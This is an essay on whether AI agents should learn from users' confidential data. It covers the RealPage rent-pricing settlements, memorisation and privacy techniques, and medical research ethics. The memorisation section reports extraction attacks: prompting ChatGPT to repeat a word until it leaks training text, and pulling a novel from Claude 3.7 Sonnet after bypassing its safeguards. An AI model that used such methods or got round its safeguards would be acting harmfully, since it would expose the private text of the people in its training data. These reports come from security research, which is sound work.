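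The department sued in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case the following January. It alleged that the landlords and RealPage had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive information and align their prices. RealPage defended its use of nonpublic data by saying the data was "aggregated and anonymized", Newsday reported. In November 2025 the two sides agreed to a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages.

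The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes running the software from training it. When the software calculates a rent, it generally may not use nonpublic data from other owners' buildings. There are narrow exceptions, such as borrowing data from another metropolitan area for a building with too little history of its own. Training on other owners' data remains legal, within limits:

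- The data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from a lease still in force.
- Other owners' rents may train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew once the landlord has approved an offer.
- RealPage's three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models may not distinguish even between states.
- RealPage must retrain any model whose training data broke these rules.

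The Justice Department chose 12 months because that is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases run longer. It allowed differences between states because the local markets in its complaint were generally smaller than a state.

The settlement also forbids RealPage from showing one landlord another's nonpublic data in its pricing products, even if the data are old, aggregated or anonymous, with an exception for some old survey data. But the training rules let competitors benefit from each other's confidential records once the records are stale. The lawyers' rules similarly recognise that information from an old case can become obsolete.

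A later settlement, with Willow Bridge, was stricter. The company manages over 240,000 homes for many owners and has its own pricing software. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says that Willow Bridge may not combine different owners' data on rents and occupancy, even for training and even though all the owners are its clients. The department wanted to stop competing owners from accessing each other's data through a shared manager. If an AI provider followed the same rule, it could use what it learned from each of two opposed users only to help that same user.

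The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit, objected that the RealPage terms restrict how the company uses data but do not stop it from collecting data. It also argued that software can push up rents without any confidential data. If RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, each could safely charge 10% more, knowing that the others had probably received the same advice. The Justice Department received eight sets of comments and stood by the terms in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

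In another RealPage case, a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements in October 2026 that give renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the renters' allegations never went to trial. Several states are still pursuing their own antitrust claims and argue that the federal settlement doesn't end them (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

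The RealPage case is relevant to personal agents because the authorities treated training on confidential data as a separate use that needed its own limits. But RealPage's clients were landlords, who supplied the data and allegedly profited together at the expense of renters, who were not clients. Ana, by contrast, is both a client who supplies data and a possible victim. Antitrust law protects competition, and it might not cover a model that helps each landlord bargain independently, but better, against tenants with children at the local school.

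The only model the settlement still allows to learn from other owners' rents predicts whether someone in Ana's position will accept a renewal offer. That may not be a mistake, since her answer to an offer is part of the landlord's business records as well as her own life. But it shows that the settlement was not designed to keep landlords from learning tenants' weaknesses.

The 12-month rule would also suit Ana poorly, because her son may be at the same school for another six years, whereas rents soon go out of date. RealPage's models learned from database fields such as dates and rents, but a personal agent's records are mostly conversation, which a language model can sometimes repeat.

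### When a model repeats its training text

A language model learns to predict the next token in its training text. It usually does this by learning general patterns, but it memorises some passages word for word. Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest exactly.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 passages they suspected came from its training data. They confirmed that 604 did, and some of these contained people's names and contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began producing training text instead, and the researchers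 recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200.

Larger models can store whole books. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, although most of the models tested had not memorised most books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the same novel from commercial products. They recovered 95.8% of it almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1.

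These results are alarming for publishers but less so for Ana, because the web contains countless copies and quotations of Harry Potter and only one copy of her conversation. Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimate that a GPT-style model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore have room for

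(3.6 × 8 billion) / 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits per token,

so it can't possibly keep most of what it reads. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also found that its new models reproduced long passages much less often than their predecessors. Google detected no personal information in the passages it classed as memorised.

But an average is no guarantee for any one person. Carlini and colleagues extracted some passages that occurred in only one training document. Fine-tuning a model on recent conversations probably increases the risk, because it uses far less text than the original training and may go over it several times. The provider can delete names and account numbers first, but Ana's landlord would still recognise her from the street, the $1,980 demand and the school around the corner.

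### Keeping the data on Ana's device

The simplest remedy is local memory. The agent keeps encrypted notes about Ana on her phone or computer and looks them up when it works for her. If the model also runs there, the notes never have to leave the device. If the model is too large for that, the device has to send the relevant notes to the provider's servers for each task, and Ana depends on the provider to delete them afterwards. Either way, local memory removes the conflict between users by giving up aggregate learning, so it doesn't help a provider that wants to improve a shared model.

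Federated learning is meant to let a provider improve a shared model using many users' data while leaving that data on their devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). The provider sends the current model to many users' devices. Each device trains its copy on local data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The provider averages these changes, applies the average to the shared model and starts again.

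Ana's emails then stay on her phone, but the changes it sends to the provider carry traces of them. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that someone who sees a single device's update can sometimes reconstruct the text or images behind it. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation addresses this by letting the provider see only the sum of many devices' updates. The finished model can still memorise a passage, and it still learns whatever the updates have in common. If thousands of phones contain evidence that parents give in at the second refusal, the model will learn that pattern.

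Federated learning therefore changes where the provider processes data more than it changes what the provider learns. It protects Ana from a careless employee or a stolen database, but does little to protect her from a landlord who uses the same model.

### Limiting what the model reveals about one person

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Suppose *D* is a training set that contains Ana's data, and *D′* is the same set without them. Training involves some randomness, so either set could produce many different models. For any group *S* of possible models, the guarantee is

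P(*D* produces a model in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*D′* produces a model in *S*) + δ,

and the same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure, which the calculations here ignore.

Suppose somebody with access to the model wants to know whether Ana's data were in the training set, and at first thinks the chances are even. However cleverly he studies the model, his confidence that they were can rise to at most

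e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, or 73%, so he remains quite unsure. With ε = 2 it is 88%. With ε = 8 it is 2,981/2,982, or more than 99.9%, so he could be nearly certain. Known attacks usually do far worse than the formula allows, so a model with ε = 8 may be hard to attack in practice. But a provider that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has told its users almost nothing about how well they are protected.

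To get the guarantee, engineers cap the influence that any one example can have on each adjustment of the weights, then add enough random noise to hide that example's contribution. Despite the noise, the model can still learn patterns that thousands of examples share.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. Per-record protection hides whether a single record, such as one conversation, was in the training set, while per-user protection hides everything a person contributed. If Ana has eight conversations in the training set, each protected at ε = 1, the limit for all eight together is ε = 8. An observer who could reach only 73% confidence that any one conversation was included might become almost certain that Ana was in the data. A user who talks to her agent every day needs per-user protection, which requires more noise or many more users.

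Google's VaultGemma (2025) shows how much ability a language model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch and released it to the public. Its privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in ten billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When given the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, it showed no detectable memorisation. But it answered about 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Google said VaultGemma's overall ability was similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

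VaultGemma learned from documents, not users' private chats, and its privacy guarantee applies to each sequence separately. If a provider used the same method on Ana's conversations, a negotiation of 8,000 tokens would fill about eight sequences. The limit for the whole negotiation would be about ε = 16, which guarantees almost no privacy. Google acknowledges that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences.

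Protection per user is possible for products that do something far easier than negotiating a lease, such as suggesting the next word of a text message. In *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022), McMahan and Thakurta describe how Google trained such a model for Spanish speakers on its phone keyboard, combining federated learning with a guarantee that covers everything a device contributed. Google states the guarantee in a different unit, but it is equivalent to an ε of roughly 9, which is again too high for the formula to guarantee much.

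The loss of accuracy is also uneven. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that it was worst for groups with little data. Capping influence and adding noise hide unusual people partly by making the model learn less from them. The tenants who can't move would be better protected, but their agent might go back to sending them the firm letter that suits everyone else.

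### Lessons that identify nobody

Even a perfect guarantee for each user would not solve Ana's main problem with the shared model. Dwork and Roth explain why in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), using the example of a study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurer may raise his premium because of the study. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so differential privacy doesn't count his loss as a breach. The guarantee covers only what others can learn because he took part, so they can still learn about people like him.

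This is the right approach for a medical study, since smokers need to know that smoking is dangerous, but it would not protect Ana in negotiations with her landlord. Suppose 10,000 tenants with a child in a nearby school have negotiated through the agent, and 7,000 of them gave in at the second refusal. The provider could publish that number with enough noise for ε = 1 per tenant, and the result would still be within 7 of the true count 99.9% of the time. Landlords would learn to refuse twice, and Ana would pay the higher rent even though nobody could tell whether she was among the 10,000.

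Refusing to share her record would hardly help her, because the count would then be 6,999 or 7,000 and the lesson would be the same. The tenants' landlords learned how to beat them from all of their records combined, even though no single record made a difference.

The provider therefore has to consider who can use a lesson against whom, as well as whether it identifies anyone. It could train separate models for tenants and landlords, as Willow Bridge must keep its owners' data apart, or it could leave out lessons that mainly help the opponents of the people who supplied them. Leaving out lessons would be difficult because the same evidence can help both sides. Ana's agent can use it to learn to hold firm at the second refusal, and a landlord's agent can use it to learn to refuse again. A general-purpose model also learns thousands of things that nobody has listed. Training separate models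 would be difficult too, because each would have less data and the provider would have to decide whether a tenant who sublets counts as a tenant or a landlord.

This separation wouldn't keep the pattern secret for ever, because a landlord with enough flats could find it in his own records. But he would then have learned it by bargaining with tenants himself, not from the agents they had hired to bargain with him.

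## How has medicine handled the conflict between treating patients and learning from them?

Every doctor learns from one patient how to treat the next, and patients are glad of it. A conflict arises when a doctor chooses a patient's treatment partly to learn something. For fifty years medicine has dealt with this by separating research from treatment and giving research much stricter rules. Some of medicine's best-known ethicists now think this separation harms patients.

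### Why research got its own rules

In 1972 Americans learned that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years studying untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The doctors let the men believe they were getting treatment and withheld penicillin long after it had become the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission to work out how to protect people in research.

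The commission set out its answer in *The Belmont Report* (1978), the source of the three principles that Bird and colleagues applied to online experiments. The report defines practice as intervention designed solely to help an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research is activity designed to test a hypothesis and so contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning conclusions that hold beyond the people in the study. A surgeon who improvises a new technique to save a patient is practising medicine, but if she sets out to compare it with the old technique, she is doing research, which needs review even if it also treats her patients.

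The commission drew this line because research mainly serves science and future patients, which gives researchers a reason to expose present patients to risks that won't benefit them. The Tuskegee doctors had shown that a medical licence and professional pride might not prevent this. American regulations therefore require a committee, called an institutional review board, to approve most research on people before it starts. The board checks that the risks are reasonable, that participants will give informed consent and that the researchers choose them fairly.

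Ordinary treatment faces no such review. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, trace the sharp division between research and practice to the commission and call it a "segregation model". The commission also worried about untested treatments and thought they needed similar oversight, but it had no mandate to investigate practice.

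### What a doctor owes the patient in a trial

The lawyer Charles Fried had already argued in *Medical Experimentation* (1974) that a doctor owes personal care to the patient in front of her. In his view, she must not treat him as one member of a group whose average health she is trying to improve, much as a lawyer must not lose one client's case to set a useful precedent for the others.

A randomised trial strains this duty because chance decides which treatment the patient gets. Fried thought a doctor who chose between treatments at random without telling her patient would wrong him even if the evidence for the two was evenly balanced, because one might still suit his own life better. For instance, surgery and radiation may offer similar odds of surviving throat cancer, but a singer will care a great deal which one he gets.

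Patients tend to assume that they are getting personal care even when they aren't. In the 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues found that people in clinical studies often thought the study's procedures were treatment chosen to suit their own needs, a mistake known as the therapeutic misconception. A patient may think her doctor picked her dose for her, when it was set by the study's written plan and the doctor isn't allowed to change it. She may believe this even after signing a form that explains the rule. If so, she has agreed to something other than what will happen to her.

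Fried's condition of even balance, which he called equipoise, is too easily upset for a trial to depend on it. Suppose two drugs look equally good at first, and after ten patients have tried each, seven have recovered on the first drug and five on the second. A doctor would then lean slightly towards the first drug, and her duty of personal care would make her stop, though the difference could easily be luck. In 1987 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed clinical equipoise, which depends on whether experts disagree, not on what one doctor thinks. A doctor with a hunch may then enrol her patient if she accepts that competent colleagues disagree with her. Nobody in the trial gets a treatment that the profession considers inferior, and the trial is worth running only if its results could settle the disagreement.

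Franklin Miller and Howard Brody objected in 2003 that Freedman himself held a version of the therapeutic misconception. Clinical equipoise makes sense only if a researcher owes participants what a doctor owes patients, which they thought was false. In their view, a researcher's job is to answer a valuable question without exploiting anybody. She needs participants' informed consent and must not expose them to excessive risks, but she doesn't have to give everyone treatment as good as they would get elsewhere.

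The disagreement matters most for placebos. If an effective drug exists, no expert thinks a placebo is just as good, so clinical equipoise forbids the comparison. Miller and Brody would allow it when there is a good scientific reason and going without the drug for a while does little harm. An American trial of St John's wort for depression, published in 2002, gave some patients the herb, some a standard antidepressant and some a placebo. On the main measures, neither the herb nor the drug clearly beat the placebo. Without the placebo group, the herb would have seemed to work as well as the drug.

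Miller and Brody seem right about what trials are for. Many trials include blood tests or scans that no doctor would order for the patient's sake, and uncertainty about the treatments doesn't justify them. But their account leaves the participant with no one whose job is to put her first. She must rely on the review board and on her own consent, and the therapeutic misconception makes that consent unreliable.

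### Does the label track the risk?

In 2013 the bioethicists Nancy Kass and Ruth Faden and four colleagues argued that "research" and "treatment" are poor labels for deciding who needs protection. One of the six, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, had helped write *The Belmont Report*. Another, the intensive-care doctor Peter Pronovost, had led a project that came into conflict with the research rules, so the group was not neutral.

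The official definition of research is systematic work that aims to produce generalisable knowledge. Kass and colleagues reply that good hospitals now do such work as part of caring for patients. American hospitals must collect data systematically to keep their accreditation, and doctors treat a very high proportion of children with cancer under research protocols. Some findings also apply more widely than others, since a surgeon's complication rate may be useful only to her own future patients, while a drug trial may guide doctors everywhere.

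Kass and colleagues also argue that ordinary care has the problems people assume set research apart: less benefit at more risk, burdens that patients' care doesn't require, and treatment chosen by a protocol instead of a doctor. By one official estimate, more than half of the treatments in use lack adequate evidence that they work. Doctors order unnecessary tests, and insurers restrict which drugs doctors can prescribe. Some trials also leave patients plenty of choice. In a trial of surgery for back pain, patients in the non-surgical group could have the operation if they felt they needed it, and 17% did.

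One striking example is high-dose chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer. Early results looked promising, and about 40,000 women received it outside research, while only about 1,000 joined the trial that could show whether it worked. The trial found it was no better than standard treatment and did substantial harm. The women outside the trial took the same risk without the protection of a review board, and doctors learned far less from their experience.

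Kass and colleagues conclude that the system protects patients too little from unproven treatment and too much from harmless learning. Deven McGraw, a privacy expert quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Privacy Policy Issues* (2013), gives an example of the excessive protection. Under American privacy law, a hospital can use patients' records to improve its own care without their permission, and they can't opt out. But if the hospital intends to share the findings more widely, the same analysis can count as research, which usually requires the patients' authorisation.

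Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kass and colleagues cite reviews in which patients in trials did no worse than patients outside them, but they also acknowledge that people who join trials differ from those who don't. An average is also a poor guide to any particular trial. The better argument is that research and treatment overlap so much that a patient can infer little about her risk from knowing which one an activity is.

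The argument also depends on a premise, which Kass and colleagues put in a footnote, that a doctor's divided aims matter morally mainly if they lead to worse care or extra burdens for the patient. Fried would have disagreed, and so would the judge in *Keech v Sandford*, who made an honest trustee give up his profits. A review board should look at risks and burdens if Kass and colleagues are right, but if Fried is right, the patient also has a claim to know when her doctor is partly working for somebody else.

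### The catheter programme

Pronovost's project is the standard example of the harm the research rules can do. A central venous catheter is a tube that delivers drugs and fluids into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria that enter with it can cause a bloodstream infection. In the mid-2000s, such infections affected an estimated 80,000 intensive-care patients a year in the United States and may have killed up to 28,000.

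Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, describe how intensive care units in Michigan tried to prevent them. The programme promoted five precautions that federal guidelines already recommended:

- washing hands
- wearing sterile clothing and covering the patient with sterile drapes while inserting the catheter
- cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine
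- avoiding the groin as the place of insertion where possible
- removing catheters that the patient no longer needs

The hard part was getting busy people to follow these steps every time. Each unit appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and Pronovost's team trained them in fortnightly phone calls. The units put all the supplies on one cart and used a checklist. If a doctor skipped a step, colleagues stopped the procedure unless it was an emergency. Staff discussed at daily rounds whether each patient still needed a catheter, and regularly saw their unit's infection figures. The team also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, and six weeks later 84% of hospitals stocked it.

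Of the 108 units that signed up, 103 reported usable data. They measured infections per 1,000 days that patients had a catheter. The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 2.3 in the three months after a unit introduced it, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half of the reporting units had no such infections in a typical quarter. A statistical model that adjusted for hospitals' size and teaching status estimated a 66% reduction.

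The study had no control group. Pronovost and colleagues could not assign units to the programme at random because every unit wanted it and wanted to choose when to start. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before they began. The units also adopted other safety measures at about the same time, and the study did not test which of the precautions mattered, so nobody can credit the checklist alone for the results.

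Later evidence makes the improvement more convincing. Pronovost, Goeschel and colleagues (2010), in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, followed 90 of the original units and found a mean infection rate of 1.1 after three years. The other 13 had left because they didn't want to pay the hospital association's new fee. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) cites a trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme, in which infections fell faster than the existing trend. The evidence on deaths is less clear. In-hospital mortality fell in 95 of the participating hospitals relative to 364 others nearby, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more.

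### How the research rules interrupted it

Johns Hopkins University, where Pronovost worked, had classed the project as exempt from the usual research requirements, so the researchers did not ask patients for consent. After a complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal agency that enforces those requirements, investigated. OHRP (2007) found that the project was research on both patients and staff and was not exempt. Johns Hopkins should have obtained full approval from its review board, satisfied the rules on consent and made sure that every hospital doing the research had formally promised to follow the federal rules. Foubister reported for the Commonwealth Fund, a health foundation, that some of the hospitals didn't normally do research and had no review board, so they couldn't easily have arranged their own review.

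The project's data collection stopped. O'Reilly (2008), writing in American Medical News, says OHRP ordered this, but the agency's letter describes it as a step Johns Hopkins took. The difference may not have mattered much to the university, since a federal agency had just told it that it had broken the rules.

The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande brought the dispute to a much wider audience with his New York Times article *A Lifesaving Checklist* (2007). He asked whether the agency was really protecting people, and called its decision to shut the programme down "bizarre and dangerous". OHRP replied two weeks later that it had never prohibited hospitals from using the checklist to improve care, according to Relias Media's *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded*. So the rules had interrupted the measuring but had not forbidden safety steps such as handwashing. Losing the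 measurements still mattered, because showing staff their own infection rates was part of how the programme worked.

OHRP (2008) closed the case in February 2008. By then the hospitals were using the checklist only to treat patients and were sending Johns Hopkins only anonymous data, so the work no longer counted as research on people. The agency added that the original project would probably have qualified for a faster review and a waiver of consent. In a public statement the next day, OHRP (2008) quoted its acting director as saying that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity".

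Baily (2008) argues in *Harming through Protection?* that the case shows rules meant to protect people can harm them. But paperwork was also part of the problem, because Johns Hopkins had claimed an exemption instead of using a lighter procedure that was available. The best evidence against the rules themselves came a few months later, when Pronovost asked whether hospitals in other states could introduce the same five precautions.

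In reply, OHRP's *Indwelling Catheter QI Procedures* (2008) explained that using the programme would not be research, because the hospitals already believed it worked and wanted only to improve care. It would become research if anyone introduced the programme for a research purpose, or altered or controlled it to answer a research question. A patient would get the same catheter, inserted the same way, in either case. A hospital that trusted the programme could therefore skip the review, while one that introduced it to find out whether it worked might need approval. This gives hospitals a reason not to ask whether a programme works, the incentive that Kass and colleagues most want to remove.

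### Seven obligations

In a companion paper, also from 2013, Faden, Kass and the same colleagues propose different rules for a learning health system, which routinely learns from the care it gives and changes that care accordingly. Their unit of analysis is the learning activity, defined as anything that involves giving care or using someone's health information and aims to improve care or the system providing it. Drug trials and reviews of how long patients wait for test results both qualify.

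Faden and colleagues give obligations to five groups besides patients: researchers, clinicians, administrators, payers such as insurers, and purchasers such as employers who buy health cover.

| Obligation | Who bears it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Respect patients' rights and dignity | All five groups | Judge whether the activity limits patients' choices, and how much those choices matter to them |
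| Respect clinicians' judgement | All except clinicians | Judge whether limiting clinicians' discretion would harm patients' health or autonomy |
| Give each patient optimal care | All five, but researchers only if they also treat the patients | Compare the expected benefits and risks with those of the care patients would otherwise get |
| Avoid non-clinical risks and burdens | All five groups | Count lost privacy, extra visits, financial costs and the like |
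| Reduce unjust inequalities | All five groups | Check who bears the burdens and who benefits, and look for ways to narrow gaps |
| Keep learning | All five groups | Run or support sound activities that are likely to improve care |
| Contribute to learning | Patients | Take part in acceptable activities that impose little, and consider taking part in others |

The obligations to patients and clinicians mostly restate older medical ethics. The obligation to reduce inequalities goes further than the older requirement to select research subjects fairly. Faden and colleagues want health systems to study groups that research has neglected, such as pregnant women with chronic illnesses, whom researchers often exclude for fear of harming the fetus. They also want systems to learn how to better care for people in sickle-cell crisis, an attack of severe pain. In the United States, many of these patients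 are young African Americans, and emergency staff often suspect them of faking pain to get opioids.

No obligation automatically outranks the others. Faden and colleagues decide how much oversight an activity needs by asking how it would affect the patients involved. A computer prompt that makes doctors double-check doses probably helps the patients it is tested on. A study that only compares existing records should not affect patients' treatment, though somebody still has to protect their privacy. A randomised trial of a new kind of drug may give patients worse care than they would otherwise get, so it needs their explicit consent.

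Choices also count for more when patients care about them. Few patients mind how often a hospital repeats a simple laboratory test, so Faden and colleagues would let the hospital study that question without asking each patient. A doctor's preference also counts for less when little evidence supports it, as when she chooses among the usual first drugs for high blood pressure.

The system would tell patients that it learns from their care, both when they enrol and later through waiting rooms, newsletters and websites. It would list its current learning activities and report what changed as a result. It would ask for consent whenever an activity might worsen a patient's care or add to their burdens.

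This is a sensible way to sort the easy cases, but the hard ones lie between them. Suppose a hospital wants to randomly assign each patient one of two common blood pressure drugs. The evidence favors neither drug and most patients have no preference, so the framework might not require individual consent. Fried would have required it, because the doctor is no longer choosing the treatment for the patient. Faden and colleagues leave the exact criteria for later work, and ethicists soon disagreed bitterly about them over the SUPPORT trial of oxygen levels in premature babies.

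### What patients owe

Patients' duty to contribute is the most radical part of the framework, since earlier codes of research ethics had never emphasised it. Faden and colleagues argue that everyone has an interest in good, affordable and fair health care, which no one can secure alone. They also argue that patients benefit from what doctors learned by treating earlier patients, so they should give something proportionate in return. Paying a bill or taxes doesn't fulfil this duty, because money can't supply the missing knowledge.

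The duty covers things like having one's details in a registry, letting researchers review records that don't identify anyone, and answering questions about one's care, but nobody has a duty to join a trial of an experimental device. It applies only if the activity is reasonably likely to improve care and the data is secure. Faden and colleagues think these conditions probably hold in integrated health systems that have secure electronic records and adjust their care directly in response to what they learn.

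This argument is a more careful version of the reciprocity argument that Ana should share her negotiation. It fits medicine better because one patient rarely loses when another's treatment improves. Health systems also have a practical reason not to rely on volunteers. *Learning to Regulate Learning Healthcare Systems* (2019) notes that asking for consent can leave even a harmless study with an unrepresentative sample.

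But Faden and colleagues also make contributing a condition of being a patient in a learning health system. A patient can decide whether to honour a duty, but she has to accept this condition to see a doctor, and she has little choice if there is only one hospital nearby. Reciprocity also requires that she get something back. A health system has a weak claim on her if it collects her data but never changes its care, or if she can't afford the improvements.

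### Two replies from the critics

Emily Largent, Franklin Miller and Steven Joffe share Faden and colleagues' goal of bringing research and care closer together, and had argued for it in 2011. But in their reply to the framework, they maintain that the distinction between research and care has more moral force than Faden and colleagues concede. They also think the framework leaves the role of independent oversight unclear and neglects stewardship, the duty to manage well what one holds for others.

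The blood pressure trial shows why the distinction might still matter. Even if both drugs are equally good, a patient can reasonably want to know whether her doctor chose hers or a computer assigned it at random. Her doctor may also have to choose between switching her drug at the first side effect and keeping her on it long enough to produce a clean result. The risk may be tiny, but a doctor who also wants the result is badly placed to judge her own handling of that choice, so it helps to have an independent reviewer ask who will make it and how.

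*Learning to Regulate Learning Healthcare Systems* argues that grouping different practices together as "learning activities" hides the differences that determine which safeguards each one needs. It compares three examples involving anxiety. Patients may suffer needlessly in a trial that gives some of them a placebo although a proven treatment exists, so such a trial requires full ethical review and informed consent. A study that only observes patients but adds blood tests and intrusive questionnaires needs consent and at least a shorter review. A psychiatrist who discusses ordinary treatments with her patient needs no review.

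This criticism is only partly fair to Faden and colleagues, who also expect different activities to need different safeguards. The paper accepts that a single set of ethical principles could cover them all, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether "research" is still a useful warning sign. It probably is for trials, where the aims of treating and learning can conflict, but much less so for studies of existing records.

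For many of those studies, the 2019 paper suggests a different model, public health surveillance. Health authorities continuously collect data on diseases so that they can act on them, usually without asking each patient, and a database that tracks the side effects of new drugs does much the same. The paper would therefore exempt a learning activity from ethical review and individual consent if it meets three conditions:

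- It covers the whole health system or everyone with a certain condition, so it doesn't single out a particular community.
- The public can scrutinise it, for example through patients' representatives and a website where each patient can see which projects used her data.
- A state health body runs it or collaborates in it, and is publicly accountable for it.

This proposal is appealing because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of each patient or of a company. A democratic state has legal authority to collect the data and, at least in principle, no commercial interest in them. If an outside sponsor conducts the research, the exemption no longer applies and the study needs at least an ethical review.

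The requirement to cover everyone means that a study of one population, such as pregnant women, would need extra safeguards against stigma and discrimination. Those safeguards are reasonable, but they would slow some of the studies that Faden and colleagues consider most overdue. The proposal would be easier to apply in a country with a national health service than in the United States, where many separate institutions hold patients' data.

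### What happened in practice

Ten years after the framework appeared, Faden and Kass, two of its main authors, were disappointed. In *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems*, Califf, Faden and colleagues (2023) write that research built into routine care was still fairly uncommon in the United States. Reviews had found only a handful of institutions doing it, on a small scale. Faden and Kass wrote the paper with Robert Califf, who then headed the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines.

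Health-system leaders across the country had described a similar situation. Hospitals were getting better at producing evidence from routine care, but had "stunningly few" ways to ensure that the findings changed treatment. This impression comes from conversations rather than a survey. If it is right, most American patients owe less under the framework than its authors hoped, because their health systems don't reliably use what they learn to improve care.

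Research ethics is only part of the explanation, and removing review boards would leave the other obstacles in place. Califf and colleagues blame federal rules designed for trials of experimental products, which give little guidance on when a comparison of approved treatments counts as minimal risk. They also point out that hospitals built their electronic records around billing. A hospital that studies its own results may discover that its care is poor, and it has little financial reason to share data with competitors.

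Recent reviews suggest that work on the ethics of learning health systems has lagged behind work on the technology. *Charting progress in learning health systems* (2025) examined 145 models and frameworks. Of these, 83% covered science and information technology, 57% partnerships between patients and clinicians, and 48% structure and governance, but only about a quarter included equity or ethics. In *Evaluating health organization readiness for implementing a learning health system*, Giroux, Thomas and colleagues (2026) found few tools designed to check whether an organisation is ready to become one. Published ethical advice for working systems is mostly about collecting and analysing data, with much less on changing care in response, and it is inconsistent on consent and review.

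Much of the learning has moved to organisations that the framework was not designed for. Califf and colleagues list insurers, drug companies, data brokers and makers of health apps and wearable devices, which profit greatly from gathering and analysing health data, mainly to guide business decisions. Most of them do not treat patients, and many work outside the rules on ethical review and consent that were enforced against Pronovost.

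## Is an assistant that keeps learning doing research on its users?

A company can be doing research even if the research rules don't cover it. Bioethicists have debated the question most carefully for medical software that keeps learning after hospitals start using it. Most medical AI is "locked", meaning that the manufacturer finalizes it before sale and the same scan always produces the same answer. An adaptive system keeps adjusting itself to data from the patients it helps to diagnose. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* that there is a strong case for calling this research and treating the patients as research subjects.

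### The argument about medical software

Sparrow and colleagues start from the distinction between practice and research in *The Belmont Report*. They regard a medical model's initial training as research, and they think further training on patients seen in the clinic should count too because the process is essentially the same. The further training also has a different aim from the patient's care. Her scan gets the same diagnosis whether or not the system learns from it afterwards, so the learning must be for later patients.

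They add that the learning creates a relationship between the patient and people who aren't treating her. A manufacturer gains from every patient whose data it can use, so it may encourage doctors to use the system on someone who doesn't need it, especially someone with a rare condition, whose data would be unusually valuable.

The learning also carries risks. The system may pick up a false association, or new training may overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Even a real improvement can cause mistakes if a doctor still trusts the system exactly as much as she did before it changed. A manufacturer may also want tests or appointments that are needed only to train the system.

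Sparrow and colleagues make an exception for learning that serves one patient. An implant that learns from a man's brain to better predict his epileptic seizures is treating him. The exception no longer applies if the manufacturer uses what the implant learned to improve other people's devices, even through federated learning. It therefore covers personalisation but not aggregate learning. By the same reasoning, Ana's agent may remember her son's school as part of serving her, but the provider is doing research when it trains the shared model on her counteroffer.

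The claim that both kinds of training are the same process is the weakest part of the argument. OHRP's answer about the catheter programme depended on a hospital's purpose rather than the steps it took, so the similar mechanics prove little about whether both kinds of training count as research.

The argument from purpose is better, though it may seem to count a doctor's experience as research, which nobody does. Doctors learn from all their patients, and a patient would be served just as well by a doctor who forgot the visit that evening. But a doctor picks up experience while treating patients, whereas a manufacturer sets up a system to collect data, label it and train on it. That difference seems large enough for the argument to apply to manufacturers and not to doctors.

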